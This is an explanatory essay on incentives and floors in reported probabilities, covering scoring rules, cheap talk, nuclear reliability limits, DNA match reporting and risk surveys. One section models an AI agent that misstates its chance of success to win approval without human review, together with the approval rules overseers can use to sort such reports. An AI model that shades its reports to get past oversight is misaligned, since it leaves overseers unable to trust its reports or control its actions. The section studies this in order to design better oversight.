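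Forecasters can also have a reason to misstate their beliefs when the decision is about them, such as who wins a prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters competing for one prize. The first believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think is 20% likely. If the first reports 95% instead, they win if the event happens, which they think is 80% likely. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games told the organizers that he had modeled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. The paper proves that no deterministic way of picking the winner gives a strict incentive for honesty, and proposes a lottery in which better scores give a better chance of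 winning.

### A release threshold of 1%

Suppose a company may release a new AI model only if its analyst states a probability of serious harm of 1% or less. The company grades the analyst with the Brier score, and the release is worth 0.0004 Brier points to the analyst. An analyst who believes the risk is 2% expects to lose (0.02 − 0.01)² = 0.0001 points by stating 1%, and one who believes it is 3% expects to lose 0.0004. An analyst who believes the risk is between 1% and 3% will therefore state 1%.

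If each Brier point were worth $100,000 of the analyst's bonus, a stake of 0.0004 points would come to $40, and approval would only have to be worth that much to the analyst to produce this result. The company can lose much more. Suppose the harm would cost $10 billion and the release is worth $100 million, so the break-even risk is 1%. If the risk is 3%, the expected cost of the harm is $300 million, and the company expects to lose $200 million by going ahead.

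The company could respond by demanding a stated risk lower than the risk it is willing to accept. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, work out when this succeeds. Their main case is an AI agent that reports how likely its proposed action is to succeed and asks for permission to act without human review. They assume that the agent's training has already fixed the score and that the overseer controls only the approval rule. The overseer can't use Boutilier's deduction, because an AI agent has no money to pay it with. By "miscalibration" they mean a gap between report and belief, so their results are about whether reports are honest, not whether they match how often events happen.

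The agent in their model chooses the report x that maximizes

γ q(x) − β L(p, x)

Here q(x) is the chance of approval after reporting x, and L(p, x) is the expected score loss from stating x while believing p. The weight γ measures how much the agent cares about approval, and β measures how much the agent cares about accuracy. Only the ratio γ/β matters. It is the value of approval in score points, which is 0.0004 for the analyst.

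Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the approval rule that serves the overseer best always distorts reports, provided that approval is not worth too much to the agent. The overseer wants to approve all the agents on one side of the break-even point and none on the other. Only a rule that bends or jumps can do this, and it makes some agents with different beliefs send the same report. If the chance of approval instead rose linearly with the report, agents scored with the Brier score would shift every report by the same amount, as long as the shifted report stayed on the scale. A reader who knew the amount could subtract it, but nearly every agent would have only a partial chance of approval.

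### The reserve report

The overseer can get the right decisions anyway by setting the bar at what Lovén and Tarkoma call the reserve report. At the reserve, lying costs an agent whose belief is exactly at break-even as much as approval is worth:

L(break-even belief, reserve) = γ/β

In their numerical example, the break-even chance of success is 40% and approval is worth 0.09 Brier points, so the reserve is 70%, because (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09. For risks, the reserve is below the break-even point instead of above it. Suppose the company again breaks even at a 1% risk of harm, but approval is worth only 0.000025 Brier points to the analyst. The reserve is then a stated risk of 0.5%, because (0.01 − 0.005)² = 0.000025.

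| Analyst's belief | Stated risk | Release? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| below 0.5% | the belief | yes |
| 0.5–1% | 0.5% | yes |
| above 1% | the belief | no |

An analyst who believes the risk is 1.1% would lose 0.000036 points by stating 0.5%, which is more than approval is worth, so the analyst reports honestly. Analysts who believe the risk is between 0.5% and 1% gain by stating 0.5%. The company releases exactly the models it would have released if it knew what the analysts believed, although many of the reports are false. This result holds for every strictly proper score, and the company doesn't need to know how common each belief is.

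The bar can be gradual instead of a sharp cutoff. In this example, the company could raise the chance of approval steadily from zero at a stated 0.75% to certainty at 0.5%, and the decisions would be the same. If the chance rises more slowly, some decisions will be wrong. Lovén and Tarkoma show that, for common scores, when the steepness is just below what is required, the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall, so halving the shortfall cuts the loss to about an eighth.

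Such a bar works for a reader who only approves or refuses. Lovén and Tarkoma warn about other readers, such as a clinician who acts on a triage score or an insurer who sets a premium. An insurer who believes the stated 0.5% may charge half of what the risk justifies. No correction can recover the belief behind an individual report, because every belief from 0.5% to 1% leads to the same report of 0.5%.

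Setting the bar correctly also requires the overseer to estimate accurately how much the agent values approval. If approval is worth 0.0001 points instead of 0.000025, a bar at 0.5% lets through every belief up to 1.5%. The model covers one decision about one yes-or-no outcome, so it leaves out repeated dealings in which an agent could lose its reputation. It also penalizes the agent for inaccuracy even when the overseer refuses permission, but when a release is refused there is often no outcome to grade the report against.

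The number of outcomes overseers need to detect the distortion in a track record grows with the inverse square of its size, so a distortion half as large takes four times as many. Comparing reports from many agents helps more, because honest reports would rarely cluster at exactly the reserve. Overseers can tell from such a cluster that people are misreporting, but not what each person believes.

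### When no bar is strict enough

No reserve exists for the analyst to whom approval was worth 0.0004 points. A reserve exists only if approval is worth no more than an agent at break-even would lose by telling the most extreme possible lie. Under the Brier score, an analyst who believes the risk is 1% and reports zero loses (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001 points on average, a quarter of what approval is worth here. Stricter bars still help a little. With a bar of 0.5%, the analyst gets releases approved at beliefs of up to 2.5%, and even with a bar of zero, at beliefs of up to 2%.

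A lottery can restore the sorting. If the company randomly approves only a quarter of the models with a stated risk of zero, approval is worth an expected 0.0001 points, and only analysts who believe the risk is at most 1% will state zero to get it. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this is the best the overseer can do among rules that turn away almost every agent on the wrong side of break-even. However, the company gives up three out of four releases it has good reason to make.

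The company could also give accuracy more weight. Multiplying the weight on the Brier score by 16 lowers the value of approval from 0.0004 to 0.000025 points, and the bar at 0.5% works again. Reducing the reward for approval has the same effect.

Another option is to switch to the logarithmic score. Stating zero while believing 1% then carries an unlimited expected penalty, so a reserve always exists. If approval is worth 0.0004 logarithmic points, the reserve is a stated risk of about 0.74%. If it is worth 0.1 points, the reserve is about one in six million. An analyst who believed the risk was 0.9% would then state one in six million because approval required it, and that number would be useless to anyone who wants to know the risk.

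A floor on reports takes away this advantage. This is an inference from Lovén and Tarkoma's condition and not one of their results, but the arithmetic is simple. With a floor of 0.1%, the strictest bar the company can set is a stated 0.1%. Reporting 0.1% while believing 1% costs

0.01 ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014

so no bar can separate beliefs above 1% from beliefs below it if approval is worth more than 0.014 points. The table shows this limit for other combinations of score and floor.

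| Score | Lowest permitted report | Largest value of approval at which a bar can sort at 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brier | 0% | 0.0001 |
| Brier | 0.1% | 0.000081 |
| Logarithmic | 0% | no limit |
| Logarithmic | 0.01% | 0.036 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1% | 0.014 |
| Either | 1% | 0 |

A floor on reported risk can weaken a safeguard whose bar depends on a graded report, if approval is valuable enough. When approval is worth 0.1 logarithmic points and the floor is 0.1%, even a bar set at the floor lets through reporters who believe the risk is as high as about 3.7%. A floor at the break-even risk of 1% is worse, because the company cannot set a stricter bar, and any reward for approval will then let through some reporters who believe the risk is above 1%. When approval is worth only 0.0004 logarithmic points, a bar of 0.74% is strict enough to keep out beliefs above 1%, so a 0.1% floor makes no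 difference.

### What a biased sender can credibly say

Scoring cannot keep a reporter honest if the event is so rare or distant that nobody will ever grade the report. A biased reporter can then say anything without penalty, which economists call cheap talk. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, show that in equilibrium such a reporter can credibly convey only which of several ranges contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

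Suppose an engineer knows the exact risk, while the reader knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 10%. The reader wants to plan for the true risk but knows that the engineer wants them to plan for 1 percentage point less. The reader cannot rely on precise reports, because if they believed a report of "5%", an engineer who knew the risk was 6% would report 5%.

At most two messages remain credible, "7% or less" and "above 7%". The reader plans for the middle of the reported range, which is 3.5% for the first message and 8.5% for the second. An engineer who knows the risk is 7% would like the reader to plan for 6%. That is equally far from both figures, so the engineer has no reason to prefer either message. The engineer prefers the first message if the risk is below 7% and the second if it is above.

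With a bias of only 0.1 points, up to seven ranges are credible, as many as the US intelligence scale has. With a bias of 2.5 points or more, the engineer can't convey anything. Sobel and Crawford prove, under some further assumptions, that communication becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar. In the engineer's case, the ranges are widest at the low end, where the engineer would like every risk to appear, so a reader learns least about differences between small risks, much as under a floor.

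This is an argument for coarse scales, but a limited one. If the sender is biased and the reader knows it, a form with two categories can convey as much as one that asks for exact numbers. But those categories arise from the reader's distrust without anyone imposing them, and if an institution imposes different ones, their meaning may drift. If the form's categories are "5% or less" and "above 5%" and the reader initially takes them literally, engineers will choose the lower one for risks of up to 6%. Once the reader allows for that, they will choose it for risks of up to 6.5%, and so on until "5% or less" covers everything up to 7%.

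Board and Blume (2007), in *Noisy talk*, find that random errors in communication can even help. In the standard version of the model, which the engineer's example follows, a small amount of noise can make both sides better off on the whole for almost every degree of bias. The reader reacts less strongly to a message that may be garbled, which can make the sender willing to reveal more. This noise differs from rounding because the reader can't tell which messages contain errors.

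### Lying costs and the end of the scale

Most reporters are somewhere between these extremes, since something discourages them from lying even without a score. They may fear an audit, dislike lying, or have to spend time doctoring figures. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds such deterrents to Sobel and Crawford's model as a penalty that rises ever more steeply with the size of the lie.

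Almost every sender then exaggerates, even though the reader isn't fooled on average. Kartik's example is a stock analyst whose firm also does business with the company under review. Clients expect a rosy recommendation and discount it, so an honest one would make the stock look worse than it is. The analyst has to exaggerate to convey the truth, even though exaggerating does the analyst some harm.

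The top of the scale limits how far senders can exaggerate. If everybody has to exaggerate, those with the best news cannot report anything higher, so they bunch at the top. Kartik shows that some bunching remains however strongly senders are deterred from lying, although it shrinks as the deterrent grows. In earlier work by Kartik and two coauthors, the scale had no upper end, so senders could always exaggerate a little more, and the reader could work out the truth from every message.

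A floor raises the bottom of the scale above zero, so more of the reporters who want a risk to look small will presumably bunch there. A reader who knows about both the bias and the floor can still estimate the average risk behind "1%", but one who takes the number literally, or wrongly believes the reporters are unbiased, will get it wrong. Lovén and Tarkoma's overseer announces the approval rule in advance and sticks to it, whereas Kartik's reader cannot commit to a response and draws whatever conclusion the message supports once it arrives.

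### Letting the biased party choose within limits

The reader can also let the reporter decide, by acting on the stated figure without interpreting it. Suppose the office in the engineer's example promises to plan for whatever figure the engineer enters. The engineer will enter the true risk minus 1 point, or zero if the risk is below 1%. Now suppose the office refuses any figure below 1%. An engineer who knows the risk is 1.5% would have entered 0.5% but must now enter 1%. The true risks behind an entry of "1%" range from 0% to 2% and average 1%, so the entry is correct on average, although almost none of the engineers who enter it believe the risk is exactly 1%.

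The table gives the average squared gap between the planning figure and the true risk, in squared percentage points.

| Arrangement | Average squared gap |
| --- | --- |
| The office plans without asking the engineer | 8.33 |
| The engineer sends one of two credible messages | 3.08 |
| The engineer chooses any figure | 0.93 |
| The engineer chooses, with a floor of 1% | 0.87 |
| The engineer chooses, with a floor of 3% | 1.53 |

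In this example, letting the engineer choose works much better than cheap talk, and the 1% floor improves the result slightly further. No other floor does better when the engineer's bias is 1 point. A 3% floor is worse than no floor, so the office needs to know roughly how biased the engineer is before setting one.

The office also has to know the direction of the bias. If the engineer wants the office to plan for 1 point too much, perhaps to secure a larger safety budget, no entry will be below 1%, so the floor has no effect and the useful limit is a cap of 9%. If the engineer is honest, the 1% floor only adds errors. For banks, the direction is fairly clear, since a bank that reports lower risks may be able to hold less capital.

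According to Kartik, Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that a decision maker does better to let the agent decide without restriction, unless their conflict of interest is large enough that keeping control and listening to cheap talk is better. In a standard example, Kartik finds that listening can be better at every level of conflict if lying costs are high enough. Both results compare listening with unlimited discretion, and a well-placed floor or cap makes letting the agent decide more attractive.

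Sometimes the agent wants nearly the same thing as the decision maker, and no single floor or cap corrects the remaining bias. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) study an agent who recommends one of several projects. The agent agrees with the decision maker about the projects' merits but places no value on rejecting them all. A product team might be in this position if management can cancel every proposed launch. Che and colleagues find that when rejecting every project has moderate value, the agent recommends the project that will look better to the decision maker, even in cases where both would prefer another. Even the best rules without payments don't remove this distortion.

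## The case for floors: the chance that the analysis is wrong

An honest analyst with no stake in the decision can still get the risk wrong. A calculated risk of one in a billion holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and arguments that look sound fail far more often than once in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

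P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The calculation gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Someone still has to estimate the chance that the argument is flawed, P(not A), and the risk in that case, P(X|not A).

Suppose a calculation puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument behind it has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound then adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the calculated figure. It would be almost the same if the calculation had put the chance at zero, because that would remove only the smaller amount.

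Nearly all of the total in this example comes from two guesses. The harder one is the risk if the argument is flawed, and the table varies only that guess.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

Retractions give some evidence of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals get. They treat this as a lower bound, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time they administer a drug, despite having strong reasons to be careful. People who calculate risks are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, so Ord and colleagues consider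 one mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable guess.

An argument can also fail because its model or its theory is inadequate. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory well, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, so they expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate. He estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years without accounting for heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet. Ord and colleagues therefore express P(A) as the product of the probabilities that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculations are correct.

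Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, an unknown error could just as well lower a risk as raise it, but if the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. For moderate risks the correction hardly matters, perhaps changing 10% to 10.001%. They also say their argument doesn't forbid every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous.

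The argument for taking the calculated figure at face value could also be wrong. If there is a 90% chance that the calculated risk of one in a billion is the right figure to use, and a 10% chance that one in a million is, the average is about one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated figure.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth by creating black holes or "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter on contact. The safety report for an earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, relied on a calculation that put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year. If each of the calculation's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated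 risk.

The safety case did contain an important flaw that the experts had missed. It relied partly on the Earth and the Moon having survived natural collisions of the same kind for billions of years. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers would find their planet intact even in a universe where such disasters are common, because there are no observers where the disaster has happened. They corrected for this effect and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so fixing the flaw did not reveal a larger risk. Because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, the risk if the argument is flawed has to be estimated separately.

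The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments that the collider would not produce dangerous black holes. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would decay at once. If they didn't, they would be dangerous only if they could shed their electric charge quickly, which current physics makes unlikely. If they could, similar black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument therefore reduces the risk that remains if the previous one is wrong.

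Ord and colleagues thought the safety report was good work but should not be the final word. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the total risk of killing everyone would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a serious flaw in the report was as low as 1 in 10,000, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had offered an argument for a number that low.

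This puts the burden of proof on those who want to run the machine, but it does not show that the risk was too high. A physicist who finds the disaster scenarios far-fetched might put the chance of disaster, if the analysis is flawed, well below 0.15%. The collider has since run for years without a disaster, but that is weak evidence about a risk this small, even before allowing for Tegmark and Bostrom's point about observers.

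### A reason to change the belief

Ord and colleagues address what people should believe. They do not propose a minimum for reported risks, and they want analysts to estimate the formula's terms case by case. An analyst who follows their advice on the one-in-a-billion calculation will believe that the risk is one in a million. The honest report is then "one in a million", and a 1% floor would replace it with a number 10,000 times as high.

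The chance that an analysis is wrong supports a floor on stated risks only if reporters reliably neglect that chance. Suppose an office has a floor of 0.1%, and an analyst calculates a risk of 0.01%. The analysis has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is 10%, so the total risk is about 0.11%. If the analyst forgets about the possible flaw, the floor raises the reported risk from 0.01% to 0.1%, which is close to the right number.

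Suppose a colleague gets the same result from two independent arguments, each with a 1% chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, which adds only 0.001 percentage points to the calculated risk. After allowing for error, the colleague believes the risk is 0.011% but must also report 0.1%. A firm that acts at 0.05% should buy a safeguard in the analyst's case but not in the colleague's, yet it receives the same number for both. The expected score loss from the colleague's report is tiny, so the problem would be hard to detect from a track record.

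With the floor in place, the second argument cannot lower the reported risk, although independent checks are the main remedy that Ord and colleagues recommend. The floor also has to be the right size. A 1% floor in the same office would make the forgetful analyst's report nine times too high, whereas it would have been 11 times too low without a floor.

No single floor can suit all subjects, because some very small probabilities are well founded. Ord and colleagues mention lotteries, which nobody could run without correctly calculating probabilities below one in a million. If a lottery sells ten million tickets for one prize and a rule forbids stating a chance below one in a million, the tickets' stated chances add up to at least ten expected winners instead of one.

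An office that worries about neglected errors could instead ask the analyst to state each part of the formula separately: the calculated risk, the chance that the calculation is wrong, and the risk if it is wrong. A reader who disagrees with one of these numbers can then still use the others.

### Reliability claims in British nuclear regulation

Engineers face the same problem when they claim that a safety system will almost never fail. A limit on the reliability they may claim is a floor on the stated probability of failure. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies such limits to the systems that shut down or cool a reactor in an emergency. According to ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, the lowest failure probability anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system is 1 failure in 10,000 demands (occasions when the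 system has to act). Without a robust justification, the claimed probability should be no lower than about 3 in 10.

In its broader Safety Assessment Principles, revised in 2020, ONR also limits claims about common cause failures, in which one fault disables several backup components at once. The claimed failure rate should generally be no lower than 1 in 100,000 demands, and higher for complex or novel systems. ONR calls this limit a judgment of "the best limit that could reasonably be supported" for a simple system with current data and methods. It would consider a strong case for a lower rate in exceptional circumstances.

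Testing is one reason the limits are where they are. If a system fails with probability q on each demand, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that q is no higher than the claim, engineers need enough tests that a system with exactly the claimed failure probability would have only a 1% chance of passing them all. The table's figures for a claim of 1 in 10,000 come from ONR, and the same formula gives the rest.

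| Claimed failure probability | Tests without failure for 50% confidence | Tests without failure for 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 7,000 | about 46,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 69,000 | about 460,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 690 million | about 4.6 billion |

The tests also have to resemble real demands, and each has to start with the system in the same state. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that if software has run for some period without failing and there is no other evidence about it, one should give only about even odds that it will run for the same period again. Aircraft makers were expected to show that some critical systems would fail less than once in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that such software might be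 reliable enough, but that testing could not show it.

ONR distinguishes conservative claims from best estimates. Its limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to conservative claims, which engineers must support with 95–99% confidence. Such a claim works like a bounded report because it means that the failure probability is probably no worse than the stated figure. Engineers normally use best estimates in the plant's probabilistic safety analysis, which adds up the risks from all possible accidents. ONR may accept a figure below 1 in 10,000 in that analysis if the evidence supports it.

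The limit also affects what gets built. The Sizewell B power station needed a reactor protection system that would fail no more than once in ten million demands. No single system could support that claim, so the designers combined two, typically credited with failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Multiplying these figures is valid only if the two systems fail independently, and the argument for independence relied on the second system being simple hardware without a computer. ONR says it is still an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems are independent enough, and it currently expects the second system to be simple hardware. A floor on claims can therefore make a plant safer by forcing its designers to add a different kind of protection instead of claiming a lower failure rate for the first system. The drawback is that they may have to add it even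 when the first system is good enough.

ONR may drop its figure for common cause failures from the next edition of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*. The draft 2026 edition still warns that common cause failure limits reliability, but the principle no longer gives a number. The consultation document, ONR (2026), explains that the revision states expectations at a higher level and separates them from detailed guidance, so the number could reappear in a supporting guide. ONR plans to publish the final text by the end of 2026.

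### Human error in US nuclear risk analysis

American nuclear analysts have a floor on the probability that operators will fail at several tasks in the same accident. If an operator misses each of three tasks 1% of the time and the misses are independent, the chance of missing all three is one in a million. But a single cause, such as an illness or a misunderstanding, could make the operator miss all of them. *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kolaczkowski, Forester and colleagues, 2005), a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, therefore suggests that the joint probability should not be below about 1 in 100,000 unless the analyst can justify a lower value. The guide's reason is that it is hard to rule out causes that analysts usually leave out, "even a heart attack".

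*Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) says this suggestion may have been meant to prompt analysts to look for overlooked causes. Many analysts instead treated it as an absolute limit, which some later guides relaxed to one in a million. In 2010 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research body, found no consensus and proposed minimum values that depend on the type of accident.

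There are good reasons to set some floor. Risk programs drop combinations of failures whose probability falls below a cutoff, so an analyst who wrongly assumes the failures are independent can remove an important accident from the results before a reviewer sees it. A floor keeps that accident in the results. Presley and colleagues add that the quality of the methods varies widely across the industry, and that no method covers every influence on a crew, such as a poor safety culture.

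However, they report that applying the same floor everywhere distorted the results. If an accident can be prevented at three independent points, the operator who misses 1% of tasks has a one in a million chance of missing all three. For an accident with five such points, the chance is one in ten billion. The floor raises both to 1 in 100,000, so the plant's managers can no longer see which accident deserves more training, and adding a sixth point would appear to achieve nothing. They also learn nothing from the floor about how to help operators cope.

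Applying the floor to each combination of failures can also count one cause several times. Presley and colleagues consider two combinations that can follow the same initial fault, each with a joint probability below the floor. Raising both to 1 in 100,000 gives a total of 2 in 100,000. But if the floor stands for the chance that a crew member has a heart attack, that one event would cause both combinations, and the right total is 1 in 100,000. With a hundred such combinations, the total would be a hundred times too high. If the floor is close to the plant's overall action threshold, the outcome can depend on an arbitrary number.

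EPRI has since developed a method that deals with part of this problem. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts first look for specific causes that could make a crew fail at a whole group of tasks. One is that the crew misjudges the situation and works on the wrong problem. If the other causes are negligible, the method assigns this misjudgment a probability of 1 in 20,000 when there is more than an hour to recover and 1 in 2,000 when there is less.

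The method keeps the floor, but as a separate event in the model that stands for everything the analysts did not consider. They attach this event to almost every operator action after the initial fault. Because it is the same event each time, the program should be able to count it once instead of once per combination, which is the correction Presley and colleagues had in mind. The calculated probabilities also stay in the model. This is close to the formula of Ord and colleagues, which adds a term for error to the calculated risk instead of replacing that risk with a minimum. The probability of the added event is still a judgment. In April 2026, peer reviewers found no fundamental flaws in the method but asked for better documentation of its technical basis.

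### DNA matches and limits computed from data

Forensic scientists in Britain limit how small a probability they report for a DNA match. They estimate the chance that an unrelated person shares a DNA profile by multiplying the frequencies of many genetic markers, and for a full profile the result can be far below one in a billion. No database is large enough to check such a small number directly. In 2001 Foreman and Evett recommended reporting one in a billion for a full match under the system then in use, and British laboratories adopted that limit. "Less than one in a billion" is a bounded report. If the calculated figure is one in a trillion, "one in a billion" is a substituted report, although it errs in the defendant's favor.

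The limit does not cover every way a match can be wrong. If a laboratory swaps or contaminates samples in a way that produces a false match once in 100,000 cases, the chance of a false match with an innocent person is about 1 in 100,000, whether the calculated probability for the profile is one in a billion or one in a trillion. A jury that hears "one in a billion" may still greatly overrate the evidence unless someone also tells it about laboratory error.

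The billion is a fixed limit, like ONR's 1 in 10,000 or the minimum default probabilities that banking regulators prescribe. In *Numerical likelihood ratios outputted by LR systems are often based on extrapolation* (2016), Vergeer, van Es and colleagues proposed computing the limit from test data instead. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the findings are if two traces have the same source than if they have different sources. Computer systems that compare traces can produce very large ratios by extrapolating far beyond their test cases.

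Vergeer and colleagues add one imaginary misleading result to the test data for each kind of comparison, same-source and different-source. They ask how extreme a likelihood ratio can be before people who rely on it would make worse decisions than people who ignore the evidence. If a system separates the two kinds perfectly in tests that include 1,000 different-source comparisons, adding the imaginary error makes its rate of false matches about 1 in 1,000. The highest ratio it may report is therefore about 1,000. With 100,000 such comparisons and equally good results, the limit rises to about 100,000.

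Unlike a fixed floor or cap, a computed limit therefore lets a well-tested system report stronger results than a poorly tested one. But it protects readers only against errors that the test data could reveal. If a laboratory has tested its voice comparison system on thousands of clear recordings, the computed limit may allow far too strong a conclusion about a whispered call on a bad line.

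## Experiments on people who give and read probabilities

In the arguments about floors so far, the analyst's belief is fixed and a rule may change the number that reaches the reader. In experiments, the format of the question can also greatly change the probability people state, even when they may enter any number. Many readers then take an official probability phrase to mean something its definition excludes.

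### Percentages and odds

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants estimated the chances of human extinction and other catastrophes. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median "superforecaster" (someone with a record of accurate short-term predictions) put it at 1%.

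FRI also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. Ezra Karger, its research director, described the survey in a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. FRI first asked for percentages. It later went back to the same people, showed them about ten events with known probabilities, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

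| Risk by 2100 | Median percentage | Median "1 in X" answer | The first is higher by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

A 1% floor would not have affected the median percentage for AI, but it would have raised the median "1 in X" answer 300,000-fold. The answer format can therefore affect how much a floor distorts reports.

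The results also make it harder to define an honest report. If someone says 2% one day and 1 in 30 million another day, and only the format has changed, they may not have a definite belief for either number to match.

The Forecasting Research Institute changed the unit and added the examples at the same time, and respondents were also answering for the second time, so the survey can't show which of these mattered most. People who commented on the institute's announcement disagreed about the answer. One proposed a test comparing examples written as percentages, including the very rare ones, with a "1 in X" list of more common events.

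In a follow-up, FRI removed the rarest examples from the list, and several people then chose the lowest remaining probability. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing a floor. Nothing stopped them from entering a smaller number, but they treated the last example as the end of the scale. Karger told 80,000 Hours that they might be badly calibrated, or might only be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, their number means about as much as the words "very low", so multiplying it by the harm from a catastrophe wouldn't give a reliable estimate of expected harm.

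Karger suspects that people use percentages in the same loose way. He recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an AI optimist on a New York Times podcast and put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at about 15%.

Examples can also push an estimate up. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American will die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, and Karger said the right figure was around 1 in 50,000. This was one person answering one question, but it shows how researchers can check such methods using risks with recorded deaths, such as stings. They can't check estimates of extinction risk against past frequencies.

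### Scales with more room below 1%

Health researchers ran into this problem much earlier. On a printed 10-centimeter line running from 0% to 100%, a probability of 0.001% lies a thousandth of a millimeter from the end. Nobody can make a mark that precisely, so in practice the line has an unintended floor.

The "magnifier scale" enlarges the part of a probability scale between 0% and 1%. It was designed to reduce inflated perceptions of unlikely health events, according to *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale* (Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues, 2005). In a validation study, researchers asked people how likely they were to become the parent of sextuplets. The median answer was about 1% on an ordinary linear scale and about 1 in 100,000 on the magnifier scale. The magnifier made no difference for likely events, such as catching a cold in the next year.

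The thousandfold drop does not prove that people believed the lower answers all along. Enlarging the bottom of the scale draws attention to it, and someone with no idea of the probability may put a mark anywhere in the enlarged part. But people who did believe the chance was 1 in 100,000 could not report that on the linear scale.

The same researchers found that a "1 in X" scale performed poorly and was very difficult to use, which is a reason for caution about FRI's results. Part of the difficulty is that a larger X means a smaller risk. In *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, a review of research on presenting numbers, Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023) warn that people may think 1 in 700 is a greater risk than 1 in 500.

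A form that accepts only whole percentages can also produce false zeros, because somebody who believes 0.2% may well enter 0%. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011), in *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance*, point out that a 0% answer may come from a person who feels invulnerable or from one who is rounding a small probability. They asked participants about catching swine flu and dying from it, and let them give more precise answers between 0% and 1%. Health officials have good reason to distinguish the two groups, because only the people who feel invulnerable need to be told that they are at risk.

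Forecasters with more practice also enter zeros. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) found that 5 of 157 participants in FRI's tournament gave human extinction a probability of exactly 0, and 10 of 161 did so for extinction through nuclear war. Few of them can have meant that extinction was impossible. A floor of one in a billion would have prevented these answers while barely distorting anyone else's, so the case against a 1% floor does not apply to very low floors.

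Answer buttons with ranges are a kind of rounding rule. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 570 Americans across four surveys. Respondents estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". They typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button for a range such as "<1%", "1–5%" or "5–25%". Across all formats the median was 11% and the average 24%, but people who saw buttons gave substantially lower answers.

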